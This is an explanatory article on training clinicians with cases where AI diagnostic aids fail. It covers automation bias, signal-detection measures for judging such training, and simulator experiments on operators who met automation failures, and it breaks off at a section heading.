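# Training clinicians by exposing them to AI failure cases

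## What failure-case training is and where the idea came from

Failure-case training prepares people to work with an automated aid by exposing them to some of its errors, real or staged, and making clear that these are errors, before they come to rely on the aid. In medicine, the aid is now often an artificial intelligence (AI) system that analyzes an image, raises an alert or suggests a diagnosis, and the learner is the clinician who must decide whether to accept the output. The hope is that people who have seen the tool make mistakes will catch later ones.

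In one such session, a radiologist opens a chest X-ray that the AI has marked as normal, agrees and moves on. The teacher then returns to the image, points out a pale mass beside the heart and shows the later scan that confirmed it was cancer. The radiologist has made the same mistake as the AI, but in a seminar room, where it harms no patient.

Hospitals can find cases for this training in their own archives. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) presents cases from a study that ran commercial AI software on old chest X-rays of people who were later diagnosed with lung cancer. One patient was a 71-year-old former smoker with worsening breathlessness. Her first image left out the bases of the lungs, so the department took a second image of the bases alone. The software classified the first image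 as normal and flagged a possible nodule only on the second. The original report described both as normal. Ten months later, a CT scan showed a mass at the root of her right lung, which was stage IV cancer. This case is less clear-cut than the invented one because the original report was also wrong, and the reviewers could only suggest that exposure, coverage or zoom might explain why the software treated the two images differently.

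### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking and judging for oneself. For example, a physician who suspects pneumonia might drop the idea because the software proposes heart failure, without looking at the X-ray again. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the aid advises that a case is normal.

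The bias produces two kinds of error, which researchers count separately. A commission error is following an aid's recommendation when it is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted mistaken computer readings of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on electrocardiograms in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm and anti-clotting drugs.

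An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast-screening programme as they read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On those, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, and their eyes came to rest on the images slightly less often. In another 14 cases, the AI had marked a cancer that was not there. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, up from 21% without it. So these experienced readers made many more omission errors with the AI, but there was no comparable rise in commission errors.

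The drop of 32 percentage points is probably a poor guide to daily practice. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a usable screening tool would be, and every reader did the unaided round first. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little prior experience reading with AI.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both errors in one experiment. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did without software. Some participants also acted on false alarms. Omission errors were more common, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three task conditions.

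Complacency means checking an automated aid less than its reliability warrants, whether or not an error results. A radiologist near the end of a long list, with the phone ringing, who only glances at the films the software has cleared is complacent even if none of them shows cancer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes similar circumstances. People are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when their shift is nearly over.

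How these terms relate depends partly on the theory. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, treat insufficient checking as a possible cause of both omission and commission errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. This difference in emphasis matters for training because a course can change what people believe about a tool more easily than how much attention they have to spare.

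### What people mean by "training"

Papers and course descriptions use the one word for activities that have little in common.

The lightest is information, which means telling the user that the aid can fail. Most manuals contain such a warning. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows that users can still make many errors after being warned. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, and half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the gauges were always accurate. During the flights, the aid gave six directives that the other instruments contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, and only one student followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while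 students without any aid missed 0.18. The experiment shows that a warning is not enough to prevent these errors, but it doesn't measure how much the warning helped, because no group used the aid without one.

A second activity is teaching clinicians how AI works, what it can do and how to judge its outputs, usually in an AI-literacy curriculum. A clinician can complete one without ever having made a mistake while working with an AI. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which physicians with AI-literacy training still followed erroneous advice from a model. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane would leave the explanation of convolutional networks, a common design for image-reading software, off the syllabus. He would judge any course by whether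 it teaches radiologists to notice that a tool is failing in their own department, on their own patients. He would mostly teach working habits instead, such as forming a reading before opening the AI's output. One item comes closer to failure-case training. Radiologists would write a brief note each time they disagree with the model, so that after a year the department knows where its tool goes wrong.

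Failure-case training requires the learner to experience a failure and get feedback on it. In 2008, Bahner and her co-authors separated experiencing failures from being warned about them, in one of a pair of experiments with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. All participants heard that the aid could fail, but only an "experience group" met failures while practising. The comparison group, which got the warning but practised with a faultless aid, is called an information-only control in later chapters.

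Without the feedback in that definition, trainees may learn the opposite lesson. Nothing happens on the screen when an alarm fails to sound, so the experimenters had participants write down every fault they noticed and told them after each practice unit how well they had done. Similarly, when a radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, the scan looks to her like another normal one that the software got right, so a failure that nobody points out can increase her trust in the software.

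Many proposals for clinicians combine these activities. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, on breast imaging with AI, recommends AI literacy, explanations of cognitive bias, and sessions in which senior residents present interpretive errors to junior ones. These sessions resemble failure-case training, but they cover interpretive errors in general, which need not involve AI. *Radiology AI training and assessment* lists among its unanswered questions how radiologists can gain the confidence to override a wrong AI result and what the field means by AI literacy. A curriculum can reasonably include all of these activities, but if graduates of a mixed course do better, an evaluation can't show which part helped.

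### Why seeing a failure should help

The method is based on the idea that people come to trust an aid that is repeatedly right. Experimenters use this effect when they start with a run of correct suggestions. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten were all correct, according to the radiological society RSNA. As people trust the aid more, they check it less, because checking takes time and rarely finds an error. When the aid eventually errs, they don't make the check that would have caught the mistake. Experiencing a failure during training should interrupt this process early by lowering trust. Bahner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even a single failure sharply reduced people's trust, and infer that experiencing failures should eliminate excessive trust, and with it the basis of both complacency and automation bias.

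Skitka's experiment gives good reason to doubt this. Afterwards, the students estimated their aid's reliability at about 81 or 82%, when it had given correct notice and correct directives 94% of the time. They underrated it but still followed its wrong directives. Since they gave their estimates at the end, some of the doubt may have come from errors they noticed during the experiment. Evidently, a low opinion of a tool does not by itself lead people to check it.

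One explanation is limited attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. If a clinician skips a check because other tasks need her attention, teaching her that the tool is fallible won't reduce her workload. The review concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

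The review's verdict leaves some room for failure-case training. The finding about practice hardly applies, because simple practice with an aid that works is nearly the opposite of practice with one that fails. The finding about training does apply, but it concerns preventing the bias, which is harder than reducing it. A session that halved the number of missed cancers would be worth having even if the bias remained. The review does rule out treating a training session as a cure.

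Trust in a good aid is also mostly deserved. Skitka's students who had the fallible aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. If training had scared students away from using the aid at all, they would have lost that advantage.

### From cockpits to reading rooms

The vocabulary comes from aviation. Airlines and regulators had responded to accidents caused by human error by adding more automation, and by the 1990s psychologists were asking what new errors the automation introduced. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka grouped omission and commission errors under the name automation bias in 1996, and Skitka's report to NASA already mentioned medical diagnostics as another field that was becoming more automated, as cockpits had.

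The training method developed in process control, the supervision of mostly automated plants. The life-support experiments in that field in 2006 and 2008 deliberately included failures in practice sessions and compared the results with those of a warning alone.

By then radiologists also had an automated aid, computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Alberdi (2009), motivated by computer-assisted cancer detection, applied the research on operators to this software, with a particular interest in how omission errors arise. Pesapane thinks AI courses should teach the software's history as a precedent. American hospitals adopted it at scale and insurers paid for it, but years later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit that everyone had assumed. He partly blames how radiologists read mammograms with it. By his count, the US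 Food and Drug Administration has now cleared more than 1,100 AI devices for radiology, and the call for practice with failures now extends to them. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues want clinical training on the software and an initial "AI sandbox" in which users learn from its discrepancies.

In a simulated life-support system, the experimenter decides when the aid will fail and can tell the operator about the failure within minutes. But in breast screening, the correct answer comes from a pathology report or, for scans that seemed clear, from years of follow-up (Taib's team used three). Teachers in medicine must therefore work largely from old cases whose outcomes are now known.

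### What the evidence has to settle

A clinician who has watched an AI fail may become better at telling its wrong outputs from its right ones. Or she may just doubt all of them a little more, and so reject good advice along with bad. Either change would lead her to overrule the AI more often when it is wrong, so a study that tests clinicians only on wrong outputs cannot distinguish between them.

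**Transfer.** The software in the Welsh chest X-ray study mistook nipple shadows and blood vessels seen end-on for nodules. A radiologist can learn to discount those marks in an afternoon, but it is far from clear that this would help her with a tumour the software has missed, or with another vendor's product. The same product may also change. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that readers used to good performance might overlook a change introduced by a software update. Teachers also lack a full catalogue of AI errors. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI in screening mammography, found that the literature reports mainly false positives and false negatives, and called for more work on the clinical and radiological features associated with them.

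After the training, the clinician goes back to a tool that is nearly always right. In a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, reading with AI support found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, so a reader may work through thousands of mammograms before she knowingly sees a cancer that the software missed. Every correct output in between adds to the experience that made her trust the tool in the first place. A study that tests people only on the day of the training cannot show how long the lesson lasts under these conditions.

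## How to tell better error detection from lower trust

Suppose a hospital runs a course that shows its radiologists cases where their AI failed. Before the course they rejected 30% of the AI's wrong outputs, and afterwards they reject 50%. They may have become better at spotting its errors, or they may just trust it less. To find out which, the hospital must also compare how many correct outputs they rejected before and after the course.

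Lower trust seems to make doctors accept fewer of an AI's wrong diagnoses but also reject more of its correct ones. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), 20 doctors each diagnosed 30 written cases with a simulated AI assistant that was right about 71% of the time. For each case, they made a diagnosis, saw the assistant's, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the assistant. In cases where the assistant disagreed with them, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These are correlations, because the experimenters did not control how much each doctor trusted the assistant. Still, a course that only lowered trust would probably have the same two effects.

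### Sensitivity and criterion

A user can accept or reject an AI output, and the output can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, has a name for each. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. If the goal is to detect wrong outputs, rejecting a wrong output is a hit and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a right output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance. "False alarm" here refers to the user's error, not the AI's, so a radiologist who rejects the software's mark on a nodule that isn't there scores a hit.

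The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs the user rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs the user rejects. Over-reliance is 1 − H, and under-reliance is F.

The theory assumes that each output causes the user some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but the amounts overlap, because a wrong output can look plausible and a right one can look odd. The user rejects an output when the doubt passes a cut-off. In the simplest version, the amounts of doubt form two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. At a d' of zero, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, the person cannot tell the two apart at all. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off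 relative to the midpoint between the curves. Researchers calculate both from the two rates:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A high c means the user needs a lot of doubt before rejecting anything. Better error detection raises d', while a loss of trust lowers c and leaves d' roughly unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), in which the overseers are language models, points out that either change can affect an overseer's accuracy, so an accuracy score alone can't show which one occurred.

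### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of which are wrong. Users judge all 1,000 outputs before training, after course A, or after course B. Rejecting an output reverses it, which corrects a wrong output but turns a right one into an error.

| | Before training | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (hits) | 30 | 60 | 50 |
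| Wrong outputs accepted (misses) | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Right outputs rejected (false alarms) | 45 | 45 | 135 |
| Right outputs accepted | 855 | 855 | 765 |
| H | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| d' | 1.12 | 1.90 | 1.04 |
| c | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Final errors | 115 | 85 | 185 |

Before training, z(H) is −0.52 and z(F) is −1.64, so d' is 1.12. After course A, users catch twice as many wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones, so d' rises to 1.90.

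After Course B, users are more suspicious but no better at telling which outputs are wrong. They catch 50 wrong outputs instead of 30, so the course also looks successful if evaluators count only wrong outputs. But they reject three times as many right outputs, and d' is slightly lower than before. Users with the original d' of 1.12 who became suspicious enough to reject 135 right outputs would catch about 53 wrong ones, slightly more than Course B's users do.

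Users who took course B catch more AI errors than untrained users, but they leave 70 more errors in total. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so raising the false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points adds more errors than raising the hit rate by 20 points removes. Even the untrained users leave 115 errors, whereas accepting every output would have left 100. If the users who took course B stopped using the system altogether, they would show algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it outperforms the alternative.

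A hospital might still prefer course B to no course. After course B, radiologists reject 20 more wrong outputs and 90 more right ones, so the course is worth having if a missed AI error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a needless rejection. That could well be true in cancer screening, where missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy patient, and a rejection may only lead to a second look. But a hospital that wants this trade-off can ask its radiologists to be more suspicious, without showing them failure cases.

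The mix of outputs in the test can also make a harmful course look helpful. Suppose the evaluators use 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones, with H and F unchanged. Users now make 75 errors before training and 65 after course B. With these rates, course B reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, as it was in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues. Researchers have good reason to build such tests, because a realistic set would contain too few wrong outputs to measure error detection. But they should then recalculate total errors using the tool's real error rate.

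A fall in the criterion, c, does not prove that users trust the AI less. Course A lowers c from 1.08 to 0.70, although its users reject correct outputs no more often than before. Because c is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the user's cut-off, it falls when the curves move apart, even if the cut-off stays where it was. Evaluators should therefore publish H and F beside c.

Hit rates in real data can be just as misleading as course B's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including decisions by dermatologists and by doctors performing colonoscopies. When the AI wrongly disagreed with people, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. But when the AI disagreed and was right, they still rejected its advice 66% of the time. People mostly stuck to their first answer whether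 or not the AI was right, so the 80% overstates how well they detected its errors. Together, the two averages give a d' of only about 0.43.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the people in these datasets took too little advice, since the AI was right in 77% of cases. A course that lowered their trust would probably have raised the 80% further and made their decisions worse. (Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as the hit, so a positive c in their paper means a tendency to reject. The value of d' is the same either way.)

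### Comparing judgments before and after advice

Many studies ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. The simplest measure is how often people switch to the AI's answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists as the "switch fraction". It measures reliance but not whether switching was a good idea. Counting how often people end up agreeing with correct advice is not much better because, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes, a person may have recognized the advice as correct or may already have thought the same.

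Two other measures use only the cases in which the advice could have made the difference:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Lower trust should raise relative self-reliance and reduce relative AI reliance.

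*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) describes an assistant built to answer dermatology questions and display the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the assistant's choice, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so overall the physicians distinguished good advice from bad, but not very well.

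The results differed by whether the physicians thought the citations supported the assistant's answer. Relative AI reliance was 34% when they saw no support (17 of 50 cases) and 77% when they judged that at least one passage supported the answer (93 of 121). Relative self-reliance fell from 92% (23 of 25) without apparent support to 35% (8 of 23) with it. So when a physician was right and a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong answer, the physician usually gave up the correct one.

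This does not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the assistant's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been quicker to see support for it. Every physician saw citations, so there is no comparison group without them. The 35% figure is also based on only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

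The figures still illustrate how an evaluation with only one measure can mislead. Suppose a course taught physicians to dismiss every citation, and they then behaved as they did when they saw no support. Relative self-reliance would rise from 65% to 92%, which would look like a large improvement in a report on wrong advice. But relative AI reliance would fall from 64% to 34%. In the 219 decisions where either the physician or the assistant was right at first and the other was wrong, the number of correct final answers would fall from 141 to about 102.

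Attempts to improve reliance often involve this kind of trade-off. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 online participants advice from a language model on hard questions from the American law-school admission test. Half of the advice was wrong. Highlighting the words that the model was least certain of raised relative self-reliance from 44% to 62%, but relative AI reliance fell from 66% to 52%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A one-sentence reminder to verify the answer did better, with relative self-reliance at 56% and relative AI reliance at 71%. The reminder did not significantly improve the balance between the two when participants guessed the number of beans in a jar.

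The trade-off can also go in the other direction. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). A combined score can therefore rise even if people don't get better at telling when the AI is wrong.

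Both measures leave out cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, which is a serious gap for failure-case training. Judging from the counts in the physician study, the assistant was wrong in 92 decisions, and in 44 of these the physician's first answer was also wrong. Another example is the woman whose first chest X-ray both the software and the original report classified as normal. If training makes a clinician look again at such an image and find the tumour, relative self-reliance will not change. An evaluation should therefore also report the hit rate over all wrong outputs.

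Asking for an answer first may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure because, as Bo and colleagues point out, it makes people think about the problem before they see any advice. Radiologists who find the AI's marks already on the screen may follow them more readily than participants in such a study follow the advice they are given. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), there is still little research on whether these measures are valid across different fields.

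### A test that separates the explanations

To show that failure cases improved error detection, an evaluation needs an information-only control, a test with both right and wrong outputs, failures of both taught and untaught kinds, and a delayed retest. For example, a course might cover chest X-ray software that sometimes mistakes nipple shadows for nodules. Researchers would randomly assign radiologists to two groups that practise on the same number of films. One group sees the software make this mistake, and a teacher points it out. The other group, the information-only control, only hears about the mistake.

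Without that control group, any improvement might come from the warning or from practice. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with various kinds of AI help or none. Sensitivity rose between the training round and the test round in every group, including the one without AI. In a course evaluation that only compared scores before and after, this gain would have looked like an effect of the course. The reminder in Bo's experiment shows that one sentence can sometimes change how people use advice, so a failure-case course has to work better than a warning to justify the extra time.

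If the researchers tell the control group only that the software can fail, only the trained group will know that nipple shadows cause trouble. That knowledge, rather than the experience of seeing the failure, could then explain a better result. The control group also practises with software that is always right, which may increase its trust. Testing both groups before the training would show whether the trained group improved or the control group got worse.

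A test with only wrong outputs gives no false-alarm rate, so the researchers can't calculate d', and courses A and B would both appear to work. Some of the correct outputs should show real nodules near the nipple that the software has marked. Otherwise, a radiologist could get a perfect score by rejecting every mark in that area, and would then miss real tumours at work.

The number of wrong outputs per person also matters. If a radiologist catches all five wrong outputs in a test, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite, so researchers apply a correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, adds half a case to the hits and one to the number of cases when a rate is 0 or 1. The corrected H is 5.5/6, or 0.92, and z(H) is 1.38. A colleague who catches four of the five has an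 H of 0.8 and a z(H) of 0.84. The one-film difference changes d' by 0.54, about 70% of the gain from course A in the worked example. With so few wrong outputs, scores for individual radiologists mean little, and the researchers need many participants or many more films.

If the test contains only nipple shadows, it can't show whether trainees would notice the software missing a tumour. Researchers should calculate the hit rate separately for taught and untaught failures and compare both with the false-alarm rate. (Some user studies also measure whether people can predict which cases the AI will get wrong.) Compared with the control group, several results are possible:

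| What the trained group rejects | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More taught failures, and no more of anything else | They learned the failure pattern |
| More taught failures, and more right outputs that resemble them | They learned a crude rule |
| More failures of both kinds, and no more right outputs | They check better in general |
| More of everything | They trust the software less |

The radiologists should be retested on new films after they have used the software in ordinary work for some weeks. Without a retest, a course that makes people more cautious for an afternoon looks the same as one with a lasting effect. The retest should include right outputs as well as wrong ones, because the hit rate can fall for different reasons. Suppose that months after course A, its users reject 45 of the 100 wrong outputs, down from 60, and 18 right outputs, down from 45. Their d' is 1.93, about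 what it was after the course, so they can still tell wrong outputs from right ones and have merely become more trusting again. The hit rate alone would have suggested forgetting. They also make 73 final errors, fewer than the 85 straight after the course.

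## Process-control experiments in which operators met automation failures during training

The experiments that compared failure-case training with a warning alone used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published most of them between 2006 and 2012. The operators were mainly engineering students who were new to the system, so the experimenters knew how often each had seen the automated aid fail.

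### A simulator that records what people check

The simulator, AutoCAMS, runs five subsystems that keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions in the cabin within set ranges. They run without intervention until something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or a sensor that gives false readings. The aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and, in most versions, lists the steps for dealing with the fault. The operator orders a repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right.

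Operators can also find and diagnose faults without the aid, by checking tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes. Each of these stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for only ten seconds, which makes checking slightly laborious and lets the software log every check. The experimenters worked out in advance which readings would confirm each diagnosis. If a diagnosis takes four readings to confirm and the operator opens two before sending the repair order, the score for that fault is 50%. Checking takes time from the operator's other tasks, which are to write down one of the readings every minute and to click on an icon whenever it appears.

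The aid fails either by raising no alarm, which can lead to an omission error, or by giving a wrong diagnosis, which can lead to a commission error.

### Training with false diagnoses

In a 2006 experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarize, the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice, while a control group only heard that failures might occur. In the test afterward, the trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group did. But when the aid showed no fault, they looked at the readings no more often than the control group, so they were no more alert to faults it might have missed. This second result came from an exploratory analysis, so the team designed another experiment to test it.

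The team also published a fuller study of training with failures in 2008, with 24 participants. Again, people who had met failures in training checked more, though not completely. It is much less clear whether they made fewer commission errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants in that study followed a wrong diagnosis, or about five people across both groups. With so few errors, the study could easily have missed even a large effect of training. It did find that people who checked less were more likely to make the error, so it's reasonable to expect that more checking would help, but this is an inference from two separate results.

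### Training with missed alarms

In the 2008 follow-up experiment, Bahner and colleagues changed the kind of failure. They recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23, because one had not followed the instructions. The students learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day, they practised with the aid for an hour and met ten faults. The aid handled all ten correctly for the information-only control (the "information group"). It raised no alarm for two of the ten in the "experience group", but its diagnoses were always right.

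The test came straight after the practice, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, so the students had time to get used to a tool that worked. It then missed the tenth fault, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

The experience group watched the system more closely than the information group. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid indicated no problem, participants in the experience group opened about 19 readings per minute, compared with about 14 in the information group. This difference did not appear to shrink as the aid went on working.

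When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80% of the information group failed to notice in time, compared with 18.2% of the experience group. These percentages correspond to eight of ten people and two of eleven, which seems to leave out two of the 23 students. The groups are very small, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time.

At the thirteenth fault, the difference had almost disappeared. Again 18.2% of the experience group missed it, compared with 22.2% of the information group (two of nine people). The information group had apparently learned nearly as much from one missed alarm during the test as the experience group had from two in practice. The thirteenth fault may also have been easier to notice than the tenth, although the experience group did no better on it.

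This result means that the training had a limited benefit. It spared most people only their first error, and they would soon have gained the skill without it. In a hospital, though, preventing that first error could still save a patient from a missed cancer.

The information group's quick recovery also depended on finding out about the failure. In AutoCAMS, an unrepaired fault pushes the readings out of range, so an operator who has missed it will probably notice soon. Radiologists often get no such feedback for years, so the advantage from training, which lasted for a single fault in the simulator, might last much longer in their work. Nobody has tested this in AutoCAMS, where failures always become apparent quickly.

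### A lesson about one function

The missed alarms did not make the experience group more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, students opened an average of 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis before accepting it, with no significant difference between the groups. When the aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, 74% of all students sent the wrong repair order, and the rate was almost the same in both groups.

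Taken alone, the equal error rates at the fourteenth fault are weak evidence that the training had no effect on commission errors. By then, the information group had also met two missed alarms, and its omission errors had fallen to about the experience group's level. The checking scores are a fairer comparison because they come from the part of the test when only the experience group had seen the aid fail, but 23 students are too few to rule out a modest effect. The high overall error rate suggests that any effect was small, since about three-quarters of the students followed the false diagnosis even though all of them had by then worked through at least two missed alarms.

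The 2006 experiment showed the reverse pattern, in which false diagnoses made people check diagnoses but not watch for missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge the reliability of each function separately, which they regard as desirable in itself. The students who met missed alarms had seen only correct diagnoses, so if they had begun to doubt the diagnoses too, they would only have lowered their criterion, in signal detection terms.

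Failures of one function do little to prepare people for failures of another, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs. If the same holds for radiologists, a course with only false marks would do little to improve how they search the parts of an image the software had left unmarked.

A later experiment in a simulated control room supports the same conclusion. In it, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either worked perfectly, misdiagnosed faults or failed to detect them. A week later, all of them encountered both a misdiagnosis and a missed fault. People who had trained with missed faults showed very high automation bias when they encountered the misdiagnosis. Misdiagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did, as they had in the Berlin experiment. A course that can cover only one of these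 failures should therefore probably cover misdiagnoses, at least for this kind of aid.

Other research suggests a less clear separation between functions. Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function of a system to others. They also cite a disagreement among researchers about whether people's response to a simple warning system's alarm is independent of their response to its silence. Whether the effects of a failure spread between functions may depend on how clearly users can tell the functions apart. In AutoCAMS, the alarm signals that something is wrong and the diagnosis identifies the fault, and the operator checks them at different times. The Berlin experiments also did not compare failures within one function, such as a missed leak and a missed sensor defect. Radiologists would also need to know whether experience with one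 such failure transfers to another, since software can miss a tumour for many reasons.

### A failure at the start of use

The largest of the experiments, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), tested 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. The students first learned to diagnose seven kinds of fault by hand, and only those who passed a test on the second day could continue. On the third day, the experimenters introduced the aid, which worked perfectly in a short practice trial, and warned everyone to check its diagnoses. For two of the groups, the aid then misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. After that, it gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. To stop students from guessing when the end was near, the experimenters told them all to expect five half-hour blocks, although the session lasted one block or four.

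The early failure happened during use rather than during practice, so this was not strictly failure-case training, but it could teach the same lesson. When an operator sends the wrong repair order, the alarm stays red, so even students who followed the early false diagnosis would have learned that it was false.

The table shows how many students followed the final false diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
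|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the best evidence from AutoCAMS that meeting a false diagnosis reduces commission errors as well as increasing checking. The difference between 20.4% and 4.5% is only just statistically significant. If one more student with an earlier failure had followed the false diagnosis, the difference would not have been significant on the test the researchers used.

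The benefit also comes almost entirely from the students who met the final failure early. When it followed 5 correct diagnoses, six students who had not seen an earlier failure made the error, compared with none of those who had. When it followed 20, three students who had not seen an earlier failure made the error, compared with two who had. The earlier failure may still have protected students at that point, but these numbers are not enough to establish that.

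The researchers had expected more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, but six students made the error after 5 correct diagnoses and five made it after 20. Either two hours is too short for carelessness to build up, or these students were already as careless as they would become.

### Trust came back, but checking stayed high

The groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses also rated their trust in the aid before each half-hour block and at the end. Among students who met the early failure, trust fell sharply, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and then recovered slowly. The researchers estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. The final failure lowered these students' trust again, but by less than the early one.

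Over the whole session, students who had met an earlier failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among students who had not. The difference did not appear to narrow as trust returned. Reichenbach and colleagues also found no significant difference in how long the two groups took to decide, so the extra checks don't seem to have taken much time.

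People's stated trust in an aid is evidently a poor guide to how they use it. Students in this experiment regained their trust in the aid but kept checking it, while those in Skitka's flight experiment underrated their aid and still followed its wrong directives. Someone who evaluated this early failure by questionnaire alone would have concluded that its effect had worn off within two hours, although the students were still checking almost everything at that point.

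The lasting difference in checking is encouraging for failure-case training because it suggests that people can learn a habit of checking without remaining suspicious. But the difference was only about five percentage points, since even the students who had met no failure checked nearly everything. Opening a reading also does not show that a student understood it.

### Looking without seeing

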